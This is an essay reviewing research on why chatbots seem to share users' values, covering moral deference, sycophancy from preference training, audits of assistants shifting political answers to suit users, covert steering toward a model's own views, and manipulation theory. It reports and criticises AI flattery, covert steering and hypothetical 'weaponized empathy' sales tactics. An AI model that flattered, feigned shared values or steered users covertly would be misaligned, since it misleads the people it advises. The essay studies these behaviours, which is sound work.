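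Enoch (2014) takes the opposite view in *A defense of moral deference*. According to the abstract of a draft, *Moral Deference*, people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, so deferring to a moral expert is sometimes required, and can even be admirable.

Some invented numbers show the force of this. A person gets a certain kind of yes-or-no moral question right 70% of the time, a friend gets it right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the friend is right in

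(0.85 × 0.3) / (0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.7) ≈ 71%

of cases. If someone else will suffer from a wrong decision, insisting on making up one's own mind starts to look self-indulgent.

Enoch agrees that there is something fishy about deference, and traces this to the emotions that go with moral judgement. People care about particular good and bad things, not only about doing whatever turns out to be right. Children would presumably like a parent to stay home for their sake, not because a reliable source said it was right.

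The 85% figure is the weak point in Enoch's argument. The argument applies once people have identified a better judge, but on a cognitive island they may have picked that judge for agreeing with them. Their trust in the adviser is then partly trust in their own judgment. Enoch's argument is stronger than Hills's in cases like Jed's, where someone knows they have a blind spot and has reason to think the adviser doesn't share it. When the only evidence of expertise is a feeling that the adviser has the right values, it is unclear what the duty to avoid risk requires, and Hills's advice to work through the reasons is safer.

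### Conditions for relying on shared values

Shared values are a good reason to accept advice only if the similarity is real, meaning that the advice serves the person's aims. A warm sentence about family is no evidence of this. Recommendations the adviser made before knowing what the parent wanted to hear are better evidence, and so is a record of recommendations that were unwelcome at the time but that the parent later agreed with, as with Scott.

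The similarity also has to be relevant to the question. For the promotion, it matters whether the adviser weighs children against career roughly as the parent does, and far less whether they vote the same way. The students who preferred a like-minded adviser on the risks of scuba diving were mistaken because they relied on a similarity that was irrelevant to those risks.

Factual claims need checking separately. An adviser who puts family first can still be mistaken about the working hours, and a halo effect would make the parent less likely to notice the mistake. This condition is the easiest to meet, because the parent can ask the employer, or ask an adviser with opposite values what the like-minded one has left out.

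Finally, the adviser must have been more likely to say something else if the other choice were better. If the parent starts out 60% sure that family time is the better choice, and the adviser recommends it in 90% of cases where it is better, the value of the recommendation depends on how often the adviser also recommends family time when the job is better. If the adviser does so in 10% of those cases, the parent can be 93% sure after hearing the recommendation. If the adviser does so in half of them, the parent can be 73% sure, and if the adviser does so in 90%, the parent should remain 60% sure.

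With a human adviser, it can take years to find out how often that happens. With a chatbot, the parent can start a new conversation, change one important fact, such as halving the travel or doubling the pay, and see whether the recommendation ever changes. The recommendation should stay the same when the parent hides which answer they are hoping for. If it changes with the parent's mood but not with the facts of the job, it reflects only the parent's own feelings.

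A friend of twenty years who has talked the parent out of one job and into another could meet all of these conditions without anyone running a test. The parent has much less evidence that a chatbot meets them if it heard about the children two minutes ago. The parent can still read the chatbot's arguments and accept any that hold up, regardless of the values it seems to have.

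## How do chatbots come to seem to share a user's values?

A chatbot can sound as if it puts family first within two minutes of hearing about a parent's children. Developers train chatbots on ratings that favour agreeable answers. Users reveal some of their opinions as they type, and chatbots infer others. Some companies also give their chatbot a character or a political reputation. Any of these can make a chatbot seem to share a parent's values, even if it would have seemed just as like-minded to a parent with the opposite priorities.

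### Training that rewards agreement

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user at the expense of accuracy or balance. Much of it comes from a late stage of training, which Timoneda (2026) describes in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. The chatbot writes four to nine answers to the same question, and human raters rank them. Developers train a second model to predict such rankings, then adjust the chatbot until its answers get high scores from that model. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, so the chatbot learns to agree.

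Raters' slight preference for agreement can become a strong habit in the chatbot. Suppose raters choose the answer that agrees with the user in 55% of comparisons between otherwise equally good answers. The second model will score agreement slightly higher, and a chatbot that always gives the highest-scoring answer will agree every time. Past a certain point, training a chatbot to get higher scores makes its answers worse even by the standard the raters were supposed to apply.

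This can happen even if raters don't enjoy flattery. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of this training method, points out that assuming the user is right can look helpful. It cites an experiment in which a user's claim that 1 + 1 = 956446 made models much worse at simple arithmetic.

Newer models still tend to favor the user's leaning. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 102 models from 17 companies short messages about 30 decisions, with two versions for each decision that leaned opposite ways. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this slant has shown no clear trend since 2024.

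### Six assistants and a question about abortion

Training gives a chatbot a general tendency to agree with users, but it still needs some sign of what a user thinks. In July 2026, Timoneda tested how six assistants responded to such signs, using 7,500 scripted conversations. In those about abortion, the user revealed a position over several messages, asked "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. These scripts differed only in the user's views, which ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal.

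Two language models scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Answers that only described both sides counted as taking no position. The last column below shows how much an assistant's average position varied with the user's identity.

| Assistant | Answers that took no position | Average position, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
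| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Near the middle |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

GPT answered nearly everyone and moved towards their views, but further for liberals. It told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, while its answers to strong conservatives averaged out to a compromise. Grok moved further towards conservatives, giving strong conservatives anti-abortion answers and strong liberals roughly centrist ones. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives but about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Google's Gemma never took one. The average positions for models other than GPT are based on a small minority of answers, so they are much less certain than the refusal rates.

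An assistant can decline to answer and still not seem neutral. By the time the user asked the question, DeepSeek and Mistral had replied to four statements of the user's views, and those replies had moved towards the user. DeepSeek's reply to the last statement averaged 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals. A user could conclude that the assistant sympathized with them but was too polite to say so.

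How far the assistants adapted to the user also depended on the topic. All six moved towards the user's side on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and all six condemned Nazism even to a user who sympathized with it. On climate change, four gave almost every user the scientific consensus. Gemma often declined to answer sceptics, while Grok gave strong sceptics answers averaging 6.8 out of 10, compared with 9.6 for a user who had revealed nothing. Assistants can therefore adapt their answers to a user's opinions or keep them the same, and their developers influence which they do.

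The assistants also inferred more than the user had told them. When asked to guess the user's general politics, all six placed users with more liberal views on abortion further towards the liberal end of the scale, although those users had discussed only abortion. Only Grok's position on gun control, which the user hadn't mentioned before, varied with the user's view on abortion. Its inference about the user's politics seems to have affected that answer.

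Timoneda had run the same abortion script on the earlier Grok 3 in February. Grok 3 rarely took a position until the user's final push, but when it did, it accommodated both sides. A single AI judge scored those answers at an average of 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 took positions more readily and had stopped accommodating liberals. Its final answers to strong liberals averaged 3.9, and its answers to strong conservatives averaged 0.8 over the whole exchange.

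With refusals counted as neutral, the overall average fell only from 5.1 to 4.7, so it reflects little of this change. The change fits the political aims of Grok's developer, xAI, but the audit can't show whether the company intended it.

The audit also can't show how much the assistants seemed to share their users' values, because the users were scripts. A real conservative might feel understood by GPT's compromise on abortion or see it as a softened liberal answer.

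### Values inferred from small talk

A chatbot can learn about users from everyday conversation, even if they never state their politics. For *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat for about a month with Day, a chatbot running Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions, which didn't mention values, were to talk like a good friend. Participants sent an average of 159 messages about their jobs, friends, holidays and video games.

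A language model then used each person's chats to fill in a 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire as that person would. Its ratings matched the participant's own exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time, though two people choosing at random on the six-point scale would come that close 44% of the time. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 75% preferred the one based on their own answers to the one based on the model's.

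The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. It also treated not mentioning a topic as not caring about it. One man had never discussed national security with Day, so the model rated its importance to him at 2 out of 6, while he had rated it 5. It inferred from another participant's cheap kebab that he didn't care about wealth. It also confused private embarrassment with concern about public image, and rated a shy woman's desire to avoid being shamed at 6 when she had rated it 3.

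The model's explanations were persuasive even when the evidence was poor. The man who had rated national security at 5 read the model's reasoning and began to think the lower score was right. Perceived value similarity can therefore rise because users come to see their own values as closer to the AI's guess, even though the guess has not become more accurate.

At the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, while only 7 agreed that it can have them. Some of the 13 had held that view at the start. All 13 had just spent two hours looking at detailed portraits of themselves, which most chatbot users never see.

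Yun and colleagues warn that chatbots could practise "weaponized empathy", using an apparent understanding of someone's values to steer them or extract information from them. Day, the study's chatbot, had no hidden aim, so the study doesn't show how well this would work. But many commercial chatbots now remember their users, and 17 of the 20 participants were worried about companies building profiles of users' values.

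### Characters and brands

A company can also give a chatbot values before anyone talks to it. The left- and right-leaning fact-checkers that people used on political headlines ran on the same language model but had different instructions and news sources. A company could make a religious chatbot in much the same way, by telling a general-purpose model to answer from the teachings of one faith.

xAI has done something broader with Grok. After an early audit found that Grok leaned left, the company promised in 2023 to make it more neutral, and by 2025 its answers to a fixed set of questions had moved to the right, according to Timoneda. Grok's anti-woke reputation may therefore give conservatives a reason to expect shared values before they read a single answer.

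Chatbots don't always follow their instructions for a whole conversation. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) told three open models to favour one of two opposed values, such as power over universalism. Another model played a user who favoured either the same value or its opposite. Over ten turns, the researchers used each model's internal activity to estimate which value was stronger.

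All three models initially favoured universalism over power and self-direction over security. When the instructions and the simulated user favoured opposing values, the value that matched this initial preference usually prevailed. For example, when ordinary written instructions favoured power and the user favoured universalism, all three models moved towards universalism between the first and last turns. The models were fairly old and the user was simulated, but a chatbot marketed as a defender of traditional values might similarly move away from them when a user argues back.

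These leanings probably make chatbots seem more like-minded to some groups than to others. The models that Liscio and colleagues tested are closer in values to a user who puts independence first than to one who puts security first. Chatbots may also misread a user who cares about tradition, as in the month of chats with Day. This would fit the earlier survey finding that Republicans saw a stronger left-wing slant in language models' answers than Democrats did. But seeing a political slant is different from thinking that a chatbot doesn't share one's values, and a conservative who uses Grok may have the opposite impression.

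Experience with chatbots may matter too. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly enjoyed their conversations about half a standard deviation more than less frequent users did. The frequent users may have learned to get more out of chatbots, or people who dislike chatbots may avoid them.

### The same model with opposite users

A strong liberal and a strong conservative who each asked DeepSeek about abortion could both conclude that it shared their values. They can't both be right, at least if having values means holding to them when the other person disagrees. Neither would notice the contradiction without comparing the two conversations.

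Yun and colleagues deliberately produced a similar contrast. They had an AI use the chats with Day to answer personal questions as each participant would, and then as someone with opposite values. Participants rated the imitations 4.8 out of 6 for sounding like them and the opposites 2.3. Imitating someone convincingly doesn't commit the AI to that person's values, since it can write the opposite version too.

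On Reddit, AI seems to echo the views in the text it is given, even when they aren't the user's. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed millions of comments from the site's largest political forum in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*. Comments that looked AI-assisted tended to shift from their author's usual politics towards the position of the post they answered, whether liberal or conservative. The researchers had to estimate AI use from clues such as length and predictability, so they can't be sure whether any one comment was AI-assisted.

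If a chatbot sounds family-minded after a parent has mentioned their children, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has family-minded values. Agreement from a source that agrees with everyone carries no information, as the earlier arithmetic about flattery showed. The chatbot's answer to a parent who mentions only their career would be much better evidence. Even if its values are stable today, an update can change them, as the two Grok tests, conducted five months apart, show.

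### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Someone asked whether it was wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit said that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate, as The Decoder reports.

The example comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), whose preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* tested how such replies affect people. They first gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The models said the poster wasn't at fault in 51% of cases. In the published version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did across their tests.

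In an experiment, 804 people imagined being in the wrong in one of these disputes and read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit vote. Another 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with an AI that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Participants then rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing.

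| Effect of the sycophantic AI, compared with the other AI | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain why its users felt less need to apologize. The published version covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports the same pattern.

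Everyone heard from an AI, so the experiments compare two kinds of advice and don't measure the effect of asking for advice at all. The figures for real conflicts imply that people rated their own rightness at about 5.2 after the sycophantic chat and 4.2 after the other one. Flattery would explain all of that gap if people who talked to nobody would have said 4.2, but only about a fifth of it if they would have said 5, with the rest coming from the less agreeable AI changing people's minds. Cheng and colleagues did check that their sycophantic AI endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, so the flattery wasn't exaggerated.

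Flattery may also have slower effects. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five studies with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. They found that sycophantic AI gave people emotional support immediately but changed how they approached their closest relationships. Friends who sometimes disagree may seem less satisfying by comparison.

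### Agreement that passes for neutrality

People can also fail to notice that an agreeing chatbot is slanted. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them. They saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, although the researchers had prompted both kinds to take a side.

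Chatbots instructed to agree with people made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots instructed to challenge them had the opposite effect. Conlon and Schwardmann describe these effects as occasional and report that chatbots without such instructions had no effect on attitudes. The results on perceived bias are therefore more relevant to everyday use than the results on extremity. For example, a parent who hears only arguments for turning the promotion down may well think the chatbot has been fair.

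Rathje and colleagues attribute the changes in attitude to the one-sided choice of facts, and people's enjoyment to the validation. One-sided facts can mislead even if every one of them is true, as Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Their participants had to discover a hidden rule about numbers, which was that every number had to be even. Someone who guesses that the numbers go up by two might ask a chatbot for more examples and get 4, 6, 8 and then 10, 12, 14. Because these examples fit both the guess and the real rule, they can't show that the guess is too narrow.

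About 29.5% of the participants who received random examples of the real rule found it, nearly five times the share among those who used an ordinary GPT chatbot. The chatbot's examples also made people more confident. A contested question has no hidden rule, but the parent can have the same problem if every consideration the chatbot mentions fits a decision the parent is already leaning toward.

### Slanted advice that narrows disagreement

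In an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, chatbot advice brought people closer together. It should have driven them further apart if chatbots mostly offer people arguments for what they already think. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result, 82% expected people to move further apart.

The 1,510 American participants each made ten of 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger, how to invest money and whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and prices. They first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, they then either chose without advice, talked to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The suggested opening message to the chatbot included their leaning.

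The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured the participant's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised were on the participant's side. But participants' final choices moved away from their initial leaning. Without advice, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. After the chat, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, or about a fifth, and each side had moved roughly the same distance towards the other.

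The chatbot with extra instructions was 59 points more likely to raise an argument on the participant's side, and 77% of its arguments were supportive. With this chatbot, the gap stayed about the same as without any advice. More flattery kept people closer to their first thoughts, as in the experiments on personal conflicts, but even this chatbot didn't push them beyond where they would have ended up alone.

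Choices most likely converged because slanted advice still contains information. People who lean in opposite directions have often noticed different things, and 38% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the user's leaning. Choices converged more when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments or stated more facts. People also became 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on problems with a correct answer. Choices didn't converge more in longer chats, so extra time to think probably wasn't the reason.

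People may also allow for the flattery. Suppose someone has learned that chatbots usually give about 62% of their arguments to the user's side. If a chatbot gives only 55%, they can infer that the case for their leaning is weaker than usual, even though most of the arguments supported it. A chatbot that gives 77% would mislead them if they didn't know it was unusually agreeable. Allowing for flattery could explain why people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than those who used it less. But the researchers didn't measure how much flattery people expected, and frequent users differ from other people in many ways.

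Participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In the experiments on personal conflicts, however, people preferred the sycophantic AI to one that didn't take their side. People may like the amount of agreement they get from today's chatbots but find much more than that useless or embarrassing.

Convergence isn't always an improvement. On problems with correct answers, better accuracy shows that people benefited, but nobody can say whether someone who gives a stranger more money after a chat has made a better choice. Two people with different values should sometimes reach very different answers. If both consult the same model, their answers may become more similar because each person learned something, or because each picked up some of the model's leanings.

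In the Reddit study, by contrast, comments by liberal authors became more liberal after ChatGPT's release, and comments by conservative authors became more conservative. The shift was large enough to move a typical author into the most extreme 30% of their side. The comments also became less hostile. But Wang and colleagues measured what people posted, and someone can post an AI's enthusiastic agreement without changing their mind. Much of the forum's conversation is also between people on the same side, and there an AI that echoes the previous post will reinforce what they already agree on.

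The decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied were mostly about money, and people seldom build their identity around an investment or a guess about a stranger's honesty. The researchers warn that flattery may do more harm on questions that involve people's identity. The parent's choice is probably such a question, because it is partly about what kind of parent to be.

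## When does apparent agreement on values become manipulation?

Manipulation is influence that exploits or bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing it. A chatbot can therefore echo a parent's priorities without manipulating the parent, just as good doctors and careers advisers often talk in terms of what their patients and clients care about. Most philosophers agree that manipulation differs both from giving people reasons and from forcing them to do something, but they disagree about what makes it different.

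### Hidden influence and its rivals

In debates about technology, the best-known answer is Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum's view that manipulation is hidden influence. Klenk (2021) explains in *(Online) manipulation* that they mean influence people aren't aware of and couldn't easily discover if they tried to work out what was affecting their decision. Suppose the parent's employer provides the chatbot and has told it to help fill vacancies. If the parent knew this, they could allow for it, as people do with salespeople, but otherwise they will treat the advice as impartial.

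Klenk disagrees that manipulation must be hidden, because some of it is obvious. In an example he takes from Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. He hides nothing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, a sneaky car salesman would stop being a manipulator when an alert customer noticed his tricks, though whether he manipulates people should depend on what he does.

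Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do something and picks a method without caring whether it shows them reasons to do it. The father talks about fear because it works. This definition also covers parents who bribe a toddler to put on a coat, but Klenk accepts that because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, describes two other families of accounts. One treats manipulation as trickery that gives people false beliefs, inappropriate emotions or bad reasons. The other treats it as pressure that falls short of force, such as nagging. Neither covers every case, because people can be manipulated by nagging that doesn't trick them or by lies that don't pressure them.

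### Four chatbots and a promotion

Suppose a chatbot tells a parent that it gives family more weight than career, and then recommends turning down a promotion. Because the chatbot has disclosed this leaning, the parent can allow for it or ask someone else. But the chatbot could still manipulate the parent by adding that the children will never forgive them for taking the job. The disclosure also has to be true, and the parent can't check that.

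A second chatbot would recommend the promotion to anyone. It tells the family-minded parent that the money will help the children, and a more ambitious parent that the job leads to senior management. This is reason alignment, which participants in the experiment by Park and colleagues may have liked. The political theorist Keith Dowding would object if the chatbot didn't accept the reasons it gave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his conditions for democratic persuasion rule out appeals to reasons the persuader rejects.

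That seems too strict. An atheist who openly quotes the Bible to persuade a Christian to help refugees has done nothing underhand, because the Christian can judge whether the Bible supports the conclusion. The second chatbot's omissions are a bigger problem. If it is going to recommend the job anyway, it may never mention the evenings away from home. The parent may also wrongly assume that it considered the children before reaching its conclusion, and so find the advice more convincing. To test this, the parent could say that childcare would use up the whole pay rise. If the chatbot immediately finds another family-friendly reason to take the job, the children's interests probably had little to do with its recommendation.

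A third chatbot feigns shared values, for example by saying that as a parent itself it would never miss bedtime. Gorin (2014) gives a similar example in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* Jones, a politician who is very sceptical about God, quotes Scripture so that religious voters will think he is like them. Gorin argues that Jones manipulates these voters without bypassing their reason. The trick depends on the voters reasoning from their values to a vote, which they do well, but from a false premise.

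The hidden-influence, trickery and careless-influence accounts would all count Jones as a manipulator, along with a company that told its chatbot to pose as a parent. They apply less clearly to a chatbot that learned to do this from users' ratings, because they mostly describe what a manipulator intends and the chatbot may intend nothing. Klenk leaves open whether such systems can be manipulators themselves or only tools. His account does fit how they learn, since training on ratings rewards whatever pleases people, whether or not it shows them any reasons.

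The fourth chatbot reflects the parent's values for months, in conversations about homework and bedtimes, and then uses the trust it has gained to sell an expensive tutoring service. Yun and colleagues' warning about "weaponized empathy" covers this kind of case. Gorin imagines someone who plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months and prepares by giving the victim sensible advice, sound arguments and easily checked facts. The person then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks the person was manipulating the victim all along, even though all the advice was good.

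If he is right, an auditor who checked the fourth chatbot's replies one at a time would find nothing wrong until the sales pitch. A better check would be to compare the advice it gives long-standing users with the advice it gives new users who ask the same question.

### Advice that leans towards the model's own side

Several of these cases assume that a chatbot can hold a position of its own. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models do, and whether it affects their advice, using 220 contested questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices and how far to trust AI. The researchers first made each of six models choose between two opposing answers to each question, and treated its choice as the model's own position. Then, in fresh conversations, they asked the model to argue for one of the answers, to discuss the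 question with a user who wasn't making the decision, or to advise a user who was. In the last two kinds of conversation, the user said which answer they leaned towards.

Two other language models scored every reply from −4 to 4, and the researchers gave positive scores to replies that favoured the model's own side. They then compared the reply to a user who leaned the model's way with the reply to a user who leaned the other way:

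model's influence = (score when user agrees + score when user disagrees) / 2

user's influence = (score when user agrees − score when user disagrees) / 2

Suppose a model's own choice is family time. If its reply scores 3 when the parent leans towards family time and 1 when the parent leans towards the job, the model's influence is 2 and the parent's is 1. A model that always backs the parent as strongly as possible would score 4 and −4, so its influence would be 0 and the parent's would be 4.

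When asked for an argument, all six models argued for either side with almost no trace of their own views. They differed much more when a user wanted help thinking. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral and Qwen mostly followed the user's leaning, while Grok 4.6 pushed its own view. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies, though when forced to choose, Muse had taken a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. All six models pushed their own side more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas as on policy.

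The table covers conversations in which the decision wasn't the user's own.

| Model | Replies that criticized only the user's side | Share of those that disclosed a view of the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 42% |
| Grok 4.6 | 40% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27% | 9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 19% | 0% |
| Ministral 14B | 13% | 6% |

The model's replies were one-sidedly critical of the user's position 46% of the time when it had chosen the other answer, but 16% when it had chosen the same one. Pradhan and colleagues call this covert steering, because 85% of the critical replies didn't disclose that the model had a view.

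"Covert" may be too strong for some of it. Grok gave a verdict in nearly every reply, and a user who reads "you should report it" can tell which option the reply recommends without the words "in my opinion". The 85% figure also excludes conversations in which users were making the decision themselves. In those, models stated their own view about twice as often, though still in fewer than one in five replies.

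A lean towards the model's own choice doesn't prove bias either. Any adviser who has thought about a question will find more fault with the answer they rejected. The study can't distinguish prejudice from considered judgement, because the questions have no correct answers to compare with the models' choices.

The best evidence that the position itself affects the advice comes from the models' internal activity. Ministral followed users' political leanings almost perfectly, but a simple classifier could predict from its internal activity which side it would choose, with 88% accuracy against a baseline of 53%. When the researchers altered this kind of activity in Qwen to oppose its own side, its average score in discussions with users fell from 1.29 to −1.76, meaning it argued for the other side. They could do this only with the three models whose internals they could access.

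The study used one English wording for each kind of request and had no human users, so it shows which way the advice leans but not whether that advice influences people.

### Models that change people's moral outlook

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, measured how an LLM's moral reasoning affects people's judgments. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another to reason from consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

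Half of the dilemmas involved harming someone for a greater benefit, and half involved similar harm that wasn't worth it. Comparing the two kinds gives separate scores for utilitarian and deontological inclinations. The standard formulas are

utilitarian score = share of harms rejected when not worth it − share rejected when worth it

deontological score = share of harms rejected when worth it / (1 − utilitarian score)

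Someone who rejects 9 of the 10 harms that aren't worth it and 6 of the 10 that are would have a utilitarian score of 0.3 and a deontological score of about 0.86.

Each version moved people towards its own kind of reasoning. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological scores and 0.98 in utilitarian scores. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73, still large for one session with a chatbot. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, but the deontological gap shrank by about 41% and the utilitarian gap by about 26%.

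The researchers conclude that people had internalized the arguments. But participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may just have remembered their previous answers. New dilemmas at the last stage would have been a better test of whether their outlook had changed.

The second experiment provides some evidence that it had, at least for a short time. The researchers assigned 274 Americans to one of the two versions or to a control group that judged the dilemmas without AI. Compared with the control group, the rule-based version raised deontological scores by 0.77 standard deviations, and the consequence-based version raised utilitarian scores by 0.67. Participants then rated 11 policies that the conversations hadn't covered, such as compulsory organ donation and restrictions on gun ownership. In a mediation analysis, the rise in deontological scores was linked to less willingness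 to vote for each of the 11 policies, while the rise in utilitarian scores had no such link to any of them.

As in the blap experiment, a mediation analysis can't establish the cause. The researchers also measured policy views only once, so the study can't show whether those effects lasted.

The researchers didn't tailor either version to the person using it. A chatbot can therefore change people's moral judgements without starting from their values, so a manipulator may have less need to feign agreement than one might expect.

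Conversations can shift values even when nobody intends it. *Deflecting the Value Compass* reported a temporary shift of this kind. In the study, 200 Americans wrote advice for strangers with dilemmas, such as whether to leave a city their partner liked for a better-paid job in another. Participants either discussed the second of three dilemmas with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or read a fixed text written by AI. The models had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any value.

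On a six-point scale, people who had talked to a model moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards their own interests than the readers did (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations), mostly because they gave achievement and power more priority. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference was close to zero. About a third of that drop came from the readers moving towards their own interests too, so the shift may have faded less completely than it appears. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, which may itself have had an effect.

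How much participants liked or trusted the AI didn't reliably predict how far their values shifted. *Deflecting the Value Compass* also cites an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people chatted for five minutes with a chatbot told to change their moral judgements. The effects lasted two weeks, yet participants found the chatbot about as likeable and convincing as one without those instructions. People may therefore be poor at noticing when a chatbot is steering them, and on the hidden-influence account, manipulators exploit this weakness. An unplanned drift towards self-interest isn't manipulation on that account or on Klenk's, but it could become manipulation if a company learned of the effect and used it to sell career coaching.

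### Does matching someone's values add persuasive power?

Psychologists have studied the second chatbot's method in humans. They call it moral reframing, which means arguing for a position from the listener's values instead of one's own. In experiments published in 2015, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that American conservatives were more receptive to same-sex marriage when the case for it appealed to patriotism than when it appealed to fairness. Liberals were more receptive to military spending when the case appealed to fairness. When asked to persuade the other side, most people argued from their own values and few from the other side's.

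A message reframed to appeal to different values also makes a different argument. A conservative who has often heard the fairness case for same-sex marriage may find the patriotic one persuasive partly because it is new. To isolate the effect of matching, an experimenter would have to give the same arguments to people with different values, so that each argument matched some people's values and not others', and check that the arguments were equally strong and equally familiar.

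The evidence on AI is mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews studies in which messages tailored to people's personalities or values sometimes beat generic ones, and large studies in which tailoring added little to a strong generic message. It also describes experiments on charitable giving in which an agent's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

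*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites Salvi and colleagues (2025) for the finding that personalisation raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. An increase of that size would turn a 50% chance of persuasion into about 64%. But Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4, given personal details about its opponent, with a human debater who had none, so the figure combines the effect of the details with the difference between GPT-4 and a person. The details were also mostly demographic, such as age and education, and revealed little about values.

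*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) separated the effect of personalisation from the model's general ability to persuade. Across three experiments, nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked to language models about political issues. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways: they told the model what the person thought about the issue and why, trained models on examples that included such details, and used a second model, trained on the same kind of data, to pick the most persuasive reply for that person.

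Personalisation moved people by an extra 0.4 percentage points on average, and by less than one point whichever method was used. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the best instructions up to 27%. If a hypothetical ordinary conversation moves someone by 10 points, personalisation would raise that to about 10.4, while the extra training could raise it to about 15.

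The most persuasive models also tended to make the largest number of checkable factual claims. This suggests that people were responding mainly to information, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. On the trickery account, a chatbot that overwhelms the parent with dubious facts about the job may be a greater threat than one that says it cares about family.

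These personal details mainly concerned people's politics and their views on the issue, not how they ranked benevolence against achievement. An argument based on a person's deepest values might add more than 0.4 points, but these results give little reason to expect a large effect.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two trials of donation appeals. In both, messages personalised for the wrong kind of recipient did worse than generic ones, while correctly personalised messages beat generic ones only in the second. A chatbot that guesses a user's values from something as minor as a cheap kebab, as one did in the month-long experiment by Yun and colleagues, could easily become less persuasive by trying to match them.

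Persuaders can also change what people value instead of matching it. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) asked people how much they cared about considerations such as safety and speed of development, then had persuaders argue for a proposal about AI. A persuader whose proposal was fast but risky could try to make speed seem more important. OpenAI's o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, although in an earlier, more controlled task it had been worse than humans at planning around what the other side knew and wanted.

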